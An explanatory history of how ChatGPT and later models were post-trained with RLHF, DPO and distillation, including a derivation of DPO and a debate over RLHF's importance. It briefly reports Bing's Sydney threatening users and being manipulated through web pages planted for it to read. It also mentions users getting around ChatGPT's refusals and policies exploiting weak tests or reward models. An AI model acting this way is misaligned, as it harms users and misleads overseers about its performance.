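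The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, Hu reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). The estimate used data from the web analytics firm Similarweb, not OpenAI's own records. According to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), TikTok took about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years.

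| Date | Users | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2022 | 1 million within five days | OpenAI |
| End of December 2022 | 57 million | UBS, estimate |
| January 2023 | 100 million a month | UBS, estimate |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million a week | OpenAI |
| December 2026 | About 1.2 billion a week | OpenAI |

When Heaven asked the team in early 2023 what had made ChatGPT so popular, Leike answered, "we don't understand. We don't know." The team was puzzled partly because little of the technology was new. Leike said the same basic models had been available on the API for almost a year, and Schulman said ChatGPT didn't differ much from them on standard benchmarks but was "more accessible and usable". Both also credited the training. Leike thought OpenAI had made the model more aligned with what people wanted to do with it, and Schulman said it was quicker to infer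 what a user meant. Fedus singled out the conversational data, which he said had a big positive effect. That data included both demonstrations and comparisons, so his remark isn't evidence for one method over the other. Heaven himself called RLHF "ChatGPT's secret sauce", a stronger claim than any of his four interviewees made.

### Investors and competitors

Documents that Kahn saw projected that OpenAI would have revenue of just under $30 million in 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million, not counting employee stock options. ChatGPT was free, and its popularity added to the losses at first because each chat cost "single-digit cents" in computing, according to Altman. But OpenAI now forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024.

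In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment of up to $10 billion, which would bring its total to $13 billion. Under the terms in Kahn's documents, it would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, then 49% until it had made a profit of $92 billion. ChatGPT does not fully explain the investment, because Microsoft had been funding OpenAI since 2019 and OpenAI was already raising money when it released the chatbot. OpenAI told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence.

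Google reportedly declared an internal "code red" in response to ChatGPT. It had its own conversational model, LaMDA, but it also had the most to lose, because search brought in about 60% of its revenue and a chatbot could answer questions directly. Within a few years, other developers had also adopted preference training.

By February 2023 OpenAI was testing ChatGPT Plus, a better version that cost $20 a month. In December 2026 the company said that more than 100 million people were paying, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). That is about one in twelve of its weekly users and twice the number OpenAI gave in February 2026, but the earlier figure left out business subscriptions.

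### Habryka and Christiano on what made the difference

Paul Christiano defended his early work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, arguing that the method was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because imitation worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented that he was very confused to read this right after the success of ChatGPT, where he said RLHF was "approximately the only difference from GPT-3".

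Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. He said he had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. As he remembered it, Christiano had answered that if this were true, people who cared more about capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka now thought he had been right, because GPT-3 had been out for a long time and the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up RLHF was Anthropic, which he didn't count since many of its staff came from OpenAI.

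Christiano answered that three other things mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users as an assistant, while the earlier models were for developers. It had also made the model much easier to access. And people hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so they discovered several years of progress at once. He expected public perception to catch up soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out. He thought "the effect would have been very similar" if OpenAI had used supervised learning on good dialogues.

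Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Christiano. She thought people were excited mainly because ChatGPT had a convenient chat interface and was free. She guessed that a journalist or investor would find RLHF about as impressive as a collection of cruder tricks based on imitation and clever prompts. One commenter disagreed. He had tried several times to get good dialogue out of text-davinci-002, with poor results, and found ChatGPT better on the day it came out. But he admitted that he might have prompted the older model badly. ChatGPT was also trained on dialogue, while text-davinci-002, as far as anyone knows, was not.

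Habryka's claim that RLHF was the only difference is wrong as stated, because ChatGPT's base model was GPT-3.5, which Christiano pointed out was significantly more capable than GPT-3. The claim that nobody else was using RLHF is also too strong, since DeepMind had used it for GopherCite and Sparrow in 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first work on RLHF for language models, had moved to DeepMind by then. Habryka said he would be more impressed by teams whose work didn't stem from Christiano's circle, and DeepMind's may not qualify.

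Habryka had a better argument about control. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things, and he thought it would be much harder to prevent this by writing demonstrations than by rating the model's actual outputs. Christiano replied that demonstrations, if anything, give finer control over a model's behavior, although he agreed that SFT works less well overall. He thought the main problem with earlier chatbots was their base models, which were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

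Another commenter suggested that both could be right. RLHF might improve a model's good answers only modestly but do more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones, which matter a lot to a company deciding whether to release a product. Benchmarks with tame questions would then miss much of RLHF's commercial value, because they don't test what happens when thousands of people try to get the model to say something outrageous. Agarwal's remark that ChatGPT learned to refuse from human preferences fits this view. But users got around those refusals within days, and OpenAI kept ChatGPT online anyway.

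The disagreement over money was smaller than it looked. Habryka was counting all AI investment in 2023, including internal spending at Google and Microsoft, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower category. Under Habryka's definition, he accepted that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's effect to attribute to RLHF.

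They also disagreed about whether somebody else would have done the same work. Christiano thought Schulman's team would have used RLHF "or something else equally good" without him, because Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3. Habryka thought Schulman cared enough about safety that a forceful argument about speeding up AI might have stopped him. Christiano doubted it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. If Christiano is right, RLHF could have been essential to ChatGPT even though his early papers made little difference to when ChatGPT appeared.

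The order in which OpenAI released its models doesn't show how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's popularity. For more than half a year, customers could use text-davinci-002, which had a GPT-3.5 base but no RLHF, and the general public took no notice. That could be because it lacked RLHF, or because it was a paid service for developers. A model with RLHF but no free chat page would help separate these explanations. OpenAI released one, text-davinci-003, but ChatGPT came out two days later, before anyone could have seen whether the older format would become popular.

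### Schulman's answer

In 2024, Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that if GPT-3.5 had been available for fine-tuning, "you could have made something decently close". But he didn't think a single round of SFT on purely human-written data would have been enough. Without reinforcement learning, he said, a developer would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's outputs and the model trained on the corrected versions. He described this as "something iterative that looks a bit more like RL", and said it would have been non-trivial.

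This is close to Christiano's position. Christiano spoke of supervised learning on good dialogues, and the two mostly agree if those include dialogues in which people correct the model. Schulman thinks training only on dialogues that people write from scratch would have fallen short, because even excellent human answers can be hard for a model to fit. He thinks developers needed a loop in which people respond to what the current model writes, which they could run with PPO and a reward model or with repeated SFT on edited answers.

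His answer also leaves out how much human work repeated editing requires. Editing an answer takes more work than ranking several, and every round of editing needs people again, whereas a reward model can keep scoring new answers without them. So a competitor might have come close to ChatGPT through repeated editing and still found that further improvement took less work with RLHF. OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how large the difference is.

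Schulman also thought a developer could have come "decently close" to ChatGPT by putting a chat interface on another instruction model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before. This must be text-davinci-003. He said it was good at writing and poetry but less accurate than ChatGPT about facts and its own limitations. Both models were trained with PPO, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain why ChatGPT was better in these areas. The chat data and the 30 or so examples about emails and taxis that Schulman described are a more likely explanation.

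Schulman went further in a later interview, summarized in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, and said that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, the main obstacle was not knowing what to do. That is compatible with Habryka's view that a few researchers' choices affected the timing, but it applies to every ingredient of ChatGPT, not only RLHF.

### Was Bing's Sydney a test?

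In February 2023 Microsoft began letting people try a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name, and could be hostile. *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a LessWrong post from that month, collects examples of it arguing with users and threatening them. ChatGPT, which also came from Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, rarely behaved this way.

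The writer Gwern Branwen proposed an explanation in a comment on that post. He guessed that Sydney was an early GPT-4, rather than a GPT-3 model with RLHF, and that Microsoft had fine-tuned it in a hurry on sample dialogues and perhaps some existing datasets. Habryka saw this as the experiment he and Christiano had lacked. He wrote under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that, if Gwern was right, the next best technology after RLHF had produced an "economically unviable" product. He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

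Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, discussed other guesses in Communications of the ACM. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had suggested that Microsoft might have left out a filter because it was too annoying in a search engine, switched it off to learn what could go wrong, or expected careful prompts to be enough. Marcus added that Microsoft might have tried to apply an existing RLHF model to a newer base model, and that it "just didn't work". If so, Sydney would be an example of RLHF failing, nearly the opposite of Habryka's reading.

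Gwern was right that Bing had been running on GPT-4, which Microsoft confirmed when OpenAI released the model in March 2023. OpenAI had previously told Heaven only that Bing used a "next-generation" model that Microsoft had customized for search and that incorporated advances from ChatGPT. Gwern later added a note to his comment saying that a GPT-4 without RLHF "has now been confirmed", but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has said publicly that the model was trained without RLHF. That part of his guess is still a conjecture, based largely on how Sydney behaved, and the New Yorker's late-2023 account of Microsoft's work on the model says that the work did involve RLHF.

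Even if Sydney had no RLHF, it would be a poor test of what good imitation can do. One commenter pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and the LaMDA of early 2022 did not, although both were trained without RLHF. He took this as a sign that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Habryka thought data quality was a plausible explanation but remained skeptical, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Sydney with far worse failures than ChatGPT. Sydney also read search results during conversations, and some users manipulated it by putting pages on the web for it to find. ChatGPT did not face this kind of manipulation at launch because it had no browser.

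Schulman's history of ChatGPT gives another reason for caution. He remembers the first versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI fine-tuned in 2022 as brilliant at times and unhinged at others, even though they were trained with the whole instruction-following process, which he calls the company's flagship reinforcement learning effort. If he remembers correctly, an early GPT-4 could go through OpenAI's preference training and still behave a little like Sydney.

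## Preference optimization becomes standard, 2023–2026

OpenAI spent about six months fine-tuning GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Ryan Lowe told Fortune (2023) that this included collecting human feedback on the model's outputs. Some of the feedback came from ChatGPT users, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-4* (2023). Other large developers also trained their models on preferences over the next two years, but few kept the whole InstructGPT method.

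| Model | Date | Preference method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | RLHF, details withheld |
| Claude (Anthropic) | March 2023 | Reinforcement learning, with people judging helpfulness and an AI model judging harmlessness |
| Llama 2-Chat (Meta) | July 2023 | SFT on the best of several answers, later followed by PPO |
| Gemini (Google) | December 2023 | RLHF |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | July 2024 | SFT on the best of several answers, then DPO |
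| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | Reinforcement learning with GRPO, a cheaper relative of PPO |

### GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states in one sentence that the company fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF. OpenAI withheld the training method, the data and the model's size, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. It did report that the base model and the RLHF model performed equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so human feedback contributed little to GPT-4's exam scores. Labelers preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 customer prompts, but GPT-4 had a much stronger base model, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

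Anthropic had already begun to replace some of its labelers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a new assistant without any human labels for harmfulness, partly because the company's first assistant tended to evade sensitive topics. They relied instead on about ten principles written by people, which they called a constitution.

The first stage used an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, it recommended an app. The team then told it to criticize its reply according to one of the principles and rewrite the reply to address the criticism. It could repeat this several times with different principles. SFT on the final versions produced a less harmful model. In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI model chose the one that better fitted a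 principle. The team mixed these AI comparisons with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model on both and used it for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. The test somewhat favored the new method because Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the older labels had rewarded evasiveness. But AI judgments were good enough to train on. Developers can also change the model's behavior by rewriting a principle, without collecting new labels, and outsiders can read ten principles more easily than tens of thousands of comparisons.

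Google's Gemini followed in December 2023. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) list it, along with GPT-4 and Claude, among the models trained with RLHF. In an undated brochure, Anthropic called RLHF the "current industry standard".

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its publicly downloadable model V3 with SFT and then group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as Lambert and Timbers show in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026). In GRPO, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. This average replaces PPO's value function, so developers train one fewer network.

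### Why Meta moved from demonstrations to comparisons

Meta gave the fullest account of the switch in *Llama 2* (2023). When the project began, many on the team preferred demonstrations, which give the model something to learn from at every token, and regarded reinforcement learning as unstable and "somewhat shadowy". The team first found that a few thousand carefully written demonstrations worked better than millions of examples from public instruction datasets, and stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540.

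The team then compared annotators' answers with the fine-tuned model's on 180 examples and found that the model's were often about as good. More demonstrations of the same quality would have taught it little, so Meta had its annotators compare responses instead. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than 50 for every demonstration.

Meta gives two further reasons. The first is that annotators vary a lot as writers but less as judges, and a model that imitates their writing also learns from the worst answers. The second is that imitation limits a model to what the best annotators can write. Meta also suggests that RLHF is the main reason language models now write better than annotators on some tasks, but its experiments can't establish this because it never spent the same amount of money on better demonstrations.

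Every week, annotators wrote prompts, chose between two answers from different versions of the model, and marked how much better the chosen one was. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflict. On new comparisons, each model scored the annotators' preferred answer higher only about 64% of the time. When annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, this rose to 81% for helpfulness and 94% for safety. The average was lowered by close calls, which matter least for training.

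Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection sampling, followed by ordinary SFT on the best answers. This resembled FeedME, except that a reward model selected the answers. Meta applied PPO only at the end. The third version, which was trained only on the second version's answers, became worse at rhyming, and Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions. The smaller Llama 2-Chat models were trained on answers from the largest one.

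In Meta's human evaluation, the largest model beat ChatGPT on 36% of about 4,000 prompts, tied on 31.5%, and lost on 32.5%. The prompts did not cover coding or reasoning.

Few organizations could have copied this process. An early review, Interconnects' *Llama 2*, estimated that the preference data would have cost about $25 million at market rates. That is roughly $18 per comparison, compared with less than a cent in the 2017 video-clip experiments.

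### ChatGPT's part in the spread

Much of this happened soon after ChatGPT became popular, but ChatGPT can't have been what led some developers to RLHF. Anthropic and DeepMind had both published work on assistants trained with RLHF before ChatGPT was released, and the Constitutional AI paper came out only weeks after the launch, too soon for its experiments to have been a response.

Meta is a more likely example of ChatGPT's influence. In December 2022 its main instruction-tuned model used no human preference comparisons, and seven months later it had bought more than a million. It evaluated Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT throughout, so ChatGPT was plainly the product it wanted to match. But Meta said it preferred comparisons to demonstrations because of its own review of 180 examples. Meta probably wanted a chat assistant in 2023 because of ChatGPT, but it chose the training method based on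 its own results.

Broader claims have weaker support. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024) says that ChatGPT set off a race that led to several open models, but the first model it names is BLOOM, which BigScience finished before ChatGPT's release. Google's reported "code red" is evidence that a rival product alarmed the company, but it isn't evidence about Google's choice of training method. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 does at least show that the company thought competitors would use the details.

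Some of the first open chatbots of 2023 were trained without RLHF, even though ChatGPT had already been released. Lambert describes that year as a period of simple SFT, and his examples include Alpaca. Its developers fine-tuned Meta's first Llama model on 52,000 answers from text-davinci-003, according to Durrett's lecture *Building LLM Reasoners*. They wanted an assistant like OpenAI's and got one by imitating a model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, without collecting any comparisons themselves. So ChatGPT seems to have created demand for assistants very quickly, while preference training spread among smaller developers only when it became cheaper.

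### What made it cheaper

PPO takes a lot of memory and computation to run. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that it keeps four networks in memory at once: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value function. The policy also has to generate new answers at every step. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, each step took about 330 seconds and a run lasted 200 to 400 steps, or roughly 18 to 37 hours. Meta easily had the resources for that, but its engineers first had to fix a problem that made generating answers about 20 times slower. A university group with a few graphics processors lacked both the hardware and the engineers.

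Labels became easier to get as well. By the time of Llama 2, about 1.5 million comparisons were publicly available, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Most came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. AI models could also make these comparisons, and Lambert says much of the feedback in what people still call RLHF now comes from AI.

The remaining obstacle was reinforcement learning. In May 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that developers could skip both the reward model and reinforcement learning. The method, DPO, needs only the model being trained, the starting model and a fixed set of comparisons.

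### Deriving DPO

The derivation starts from the same objective as RLHF, a score with a KL penalty. For a given prompt, training tries to make this as large as possible:

$$\text{average}\left(s(y) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{policy}}(y)}{p_{\text{start}}(y)}\right)$$

Here $y$ is an answer written by the policy, $s(y)$ is its score, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

**The best policy.** PPO approaches the maximum by trial and error, but mathematicians can write down the policy that reaches it:

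$$p_{\text{best}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

This formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its score. $Z$ is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A small $\beta$ gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring answers, while a large $\beta$ keeps the best policy close to the starting model.

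**The score, expressed through the policy.** Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives:

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{best}}(y)}{p_{\text{start}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Putting this back into the objective proves that $p_{\text{best}}$ really is the best policy. The starting probabilities cancel, and what remains is:

$$\beta \log Z - \beta \times \text{average}\left(\log \frac{p_{\text{policy}}(y)}{p_{\text{best}}(y)}\right)$$

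The first term is the same for every policy. The average in the second term is the KL divergence of the policy from $p_{\text{best}}$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. Any policy other than $p_{\text{best}}$ therefore does worse.

**The loss.** Nobody can calculate $Z$, because that would mean scoring every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and $Z$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy they are training in the place of $p_{\text{best}}$:

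$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{policy}}(y_{\text{better}})}{p_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{better}})} - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{policy}}(y_{\text{worse}})}{p_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{worse}})}\right)$$

This is the loss used to train a reward model, except that each score is replaced by $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the policy has made the answer more likely. Training the policy and fitting the reward model are therefore the same step.

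Suppose a labeler prefers the kangaroo answer about the moon landing to the encyclopedia answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the paper's usual setting. Before training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance that the labeler prefers the kangaroo answer is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Later in training, the policy makes the kangaroo answer 148 times as likely as before and the encyclopedia answer 1/148 as likely. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the gap is $0.1 \times 5 - 0.1 \times (-5) = 1$. The predicted chance is now 73%, and the loss is 0.31. For an answer of 100 tokens, a factor of 148 takes a change of only about 5% in the probability of each token.

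The loss would be the same if the kangaroo answer had instead become 148 times less likely and the encyclopedia answer about 3.3 million times less likely. DPO rewards only the relative change, so preferred answers can lose probability during training, as Ren and Sutherland observed.

DPO also gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 when the gap reaches 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

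In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution if the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices correctly, but they can produce different results from a limited dataset. With PPO, the policy keeps writing new answers and the reward model scores them, so training can correct a bad habit that appears halfway through. Basic DPO trains only on the answers in the dataset.

### From small open models to Llama 3

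Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's earlier research. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than the human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's better 57% of the time. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

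The comparison in dialogue was weaker. The team tried a publicly available PPO model but found no setting where it outperformed an untuned base model, so they used the best of 128 answers as a stand-in for PPO. The result is therefore poor evidence of how DPO compares with well-tuned PPO, although it illustrates how easily PPO fails. None of the models had more than 6 billion parameters.

For small teams, equally good results at much lower cost were reason enough to use DPO. Lambert used it to build Zephyr-Beta, an open chat model from the company Hugging Face, and Tülu 2, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. He says DPO became very popular because it is far simpler and cheaper and achieves about 80% or more of the final performance. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as less complex and more stable to train. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning generally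 produces the better final model, but the evidence is mixed.

Meta then used DPO on a model with 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also tried PPO, but DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially on tests of how well a model follows precise instructions.

Llama 3 went through six rounds of training. In each round:

1. Annotators compared answers from the latest models, and Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons so far.
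2. The best available model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one.
3. Meta fine-tuned the base model on these answers, other model-written examples and a small amount of human-written data.
4. DPO followed, mainly on the newest comparisons.

The last step made DPO training nearly on-policy, because the answers in the newest comparisons came from recent models and resembled what the policy itself would write. This partly made up for DPO not sampling from the policy during training.

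Meta also changed the DPO loss. Two answers to a prompt share formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a message, so DPO trains the model to make these tokens both more and less likely. Meta suspected that this was why some models repeated themselves or stopped abruptly, so it left them out of the loss. It also added a small SFT term, which trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, to stop that answer's probability from falling.

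Annotators could also improve their chosen answer by editing it or telling the model what to change. Meta ranked the edited version above both originals when it trained the reward model. This combines ranking with the repeated editing that John Schulman thought could have produced something close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning.

"Supervised fine-tuning" had meanwhile changed meaning. For InstructGPT it meant training a model to imitate labelers, whereas models generated most of Llama 3's fine-tuning data. But when Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on its own solutions to coding problems, the model didn't improve and sometimes got worse. It improved once Meta ran the code, let the model correct its mistakes, and kept only the solutions that passed all the checks.

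### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks directly. A program gives a reward if a mathematical answer is correct or if code passes its tests. The policy has no reward model to exploit, but it can still exploit a badly written test. The name comes from Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute released in November 2024. Its training used SFT on about a million examples, then DPO on about a million comparisons, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts.

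DeepSeek made reinforcement learning the center of training for R1, released in January 2025. It first applied reinforcement learning to a base model without any SFT, and the resulting model wrote out long reasoning. For R1 itself, DeepSeek used four stages: a small amount of SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, SFT on selected answers from the resulting model, and a final round of reinforcement learning. R1 thus used SFT to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, as InstructGPT had in 2022, but also used it after reinforcement learning to preserve what the model had learned.

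Developers still use preference training because no program can check whether a poem is good or advice is tactful, but it now makes up a smaller share of training. Lambert says developers now use far more compute at every stage and have moved more of it to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### Many teachers and one student

A developer who wants one model to be good at mathematics, programming and conversation could train it on all three together. Lambert and Timbers report that improving one ability eventually makes another worse. Training a specialist model for each area is easier and lets separate teams work at the same time, but the developer then has to combine the models.

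DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, did this with imitation. Six specialists wrote answers, and one model learned from them through SFT before a last round of reinforcement learning. A month later, the Chinese company Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash used on-policy distillation instead. "Distillation" means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. It is on-policy when the student writes the answers:

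1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The specialist for that subject reads the answer and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's.

The student is trained to reduce $\log (p_{\text{student}} / p_{\text{teacher}})$ at each token it writes. If the student gave a token a probability of 40% and the teacher would have given it 4%, the value is about 2.3, and training makes that token less likely. The average of this value over the student's own writing is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. RLHF uses the same measure as a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but here it is the whole objective.

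Distillation gives the student model feedback on every token, while a reward model gives one score for an entire answer. If a long proof goes wrong in its fourth line, the teacher model's probabilities can show where the error is.

The approach spread quickly among developers of open models, but other developers continued to train with successive stages of reinforcement learning. The recipes below are from Lambert and Timbers.

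| Model | Date | Training after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute) | December 2025 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | SFT, then reinforcement learning on text and images together |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, with distillation across stages |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | At least ten specialists, combined by on-policy distillation |
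| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | June 2026 | SFT, then two rounds of on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | Three specialists trained with reinforcement learning, SFT on their answers, then more reinforcement learning |

*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (October 2026) and *Branch and Consolidate* (November 2026) both examine how to merge several teachers into one student.

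SFT, the first step of the 2022 recipe, has survived best. Nearly all these developers still begin with it, although models now write many of the examples. PPO, which was the hardest part of InstructGPT to run, has been the easiest to replace. Olmo 3 still has a separate stage for comparisons. In other models, preference training is harder to identify because it can happen within a general round of reinforcement learning or while training a specialist model. MiMo's teacher models, for example, went through older kinds of post-training before the student model learned from them.

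### Imitation of a different kind

On-policy distillation is a partial return to imitation. The student learns to write, token by token, what a specialist teacher would have written, and the objective does not reward it for surpassing that teacher. It may still become better overall than any single specialist because it learns from all of them.

But on-policy distillation avoids two weaknesses of copying human demonstrations. The student practices on its own answers, so it learns to recover from its own mistakes. Its teachers were also trained with reinforcement learning, and distillation passes on the good answers they found that way. MAI-Thinking-1's SFT on specialists' answers is closer to copying demonstrations, as was Alpaca's training on text-davinci-003's answers.

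The mathematics behind DPO shows that RLHF is even closer to imitation. Maximizing a score with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing the policy's KL divergence from an ideal model, $p_{\text{best}}$, measured on the policy's own answers. On-policy distillation minimizes the same quantity, with a real teacher in place of $p_{\text{best}}$. In that sense, RLHF was already imitating an ideal model, although nobody had built that model and training could approach it only through the scores.

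A real teacher is more convenient, but it has its own faults. If a specialist teacher has learned to favor long answers from labelers' preferences, the student can pick up the same habit without training on any comparisons. Researchers have also begun to study "teacher hacking", the equivalent in distillation of exploiting a reward model. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) includes work on it.

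## Tests of what preference training adds to imitation, 2023–2026

When preference training became standard, nobody had properly tested how much it adds to good imitation. In the InstructGPT experiments, the RLHF model and the supervised baseline had learned from different prompts, and Meta turned to preference comparisons for Llama 2 without trying a larger budget for demonstrations. From 2023 on, researchers ran smaller experiments with tighter controls. Some used people's preferences between answers, and others used puzzles, mathematics and factual questions, where a program can check the answer. Results from tasks with checkable answers don't necessarily apply to advice or stories.

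### Why demonstrations might not be enough

One argument for comparisons is that judging is easier than writing. Someone who can't write a good wedding speech can often tell which of two drafts is better, so a model trained on such choices might write better than its labelers.

Training on comparisons also penalizes faults in a model's own answers, such as repeating the question, which SFT discourages only indirectly.

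The third argument is about made-up facts, and John Schulman is its best-known advocate. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI noted that a demonstration reflects its writer's knowledge rather than the model's.

Suppose a labeler writes answers to two questions. When asked who designed the Sydney Opera House, she writes "Jørn Utzon", a name the base model has read many times. When asked who designed the old library in a small town, she looks it up and writes "Ruth Hallam" (a name invented for this example), which the model has never read. The second answer trains the model to produce a name without any basis, and it may do the same when a user asks about another obscure building.

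Now suppose training scores the model's own answers instead: 1 point for a correct name, 0 for "I don't know" and −2 for a wrong name. If the model's guess is right with probability $p$, guessing earns on average

$$p - 2(1 - p) = 3p - 2$$

For the opera house, the chance of being right, $p$, might be 0.95, so guessing earns 0.85 points on average. For the library, $p$ might be 0.01, and guessing loses 1.97 points on average, so "I don't know" is better. Guessing scores higher than "I don't know" only when $p$ is above two-thirds. The policy samples both kinds of reply, and training favors whichever scores higher, so nobody has to find out in advance which questions the model can answer correctly.

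This works only if the scores are accurate. A labeler who doesn't look up the library may well prefer a name stated confidently to "I don't know", in which case reinforcement learning rewards guessing too. The argument is therefore stronger for reinforcement learning with a reliable source of facts than for RLHF with hurried labelers.

### LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations

The best-known case for imitation is *LIMA*, which came out in May 2023. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with users. If that is right, a few good examples should be enough to align a model.

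LIMA's training examples were 400 answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from Reddit, 50 examples from academic tasks, and 200 examples that its researchers wrote in a uniform tone. Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer was as good or better |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% |
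| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favor. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size that the team had trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of LIMA's answers, rated half as excellent, and found that 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. LIMA was less reliable on safety. Only 13 of its training prompts were harmful in some way, and it responded safely to just 6 of 10 malicious test prompts.

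The quality of the training examples mattered more than their number. A smaller model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers that had passed the team's filters scored half a point higher, on a six-point scale, than the same model trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. Adding more examples of the same kind did not reliably improve the results.

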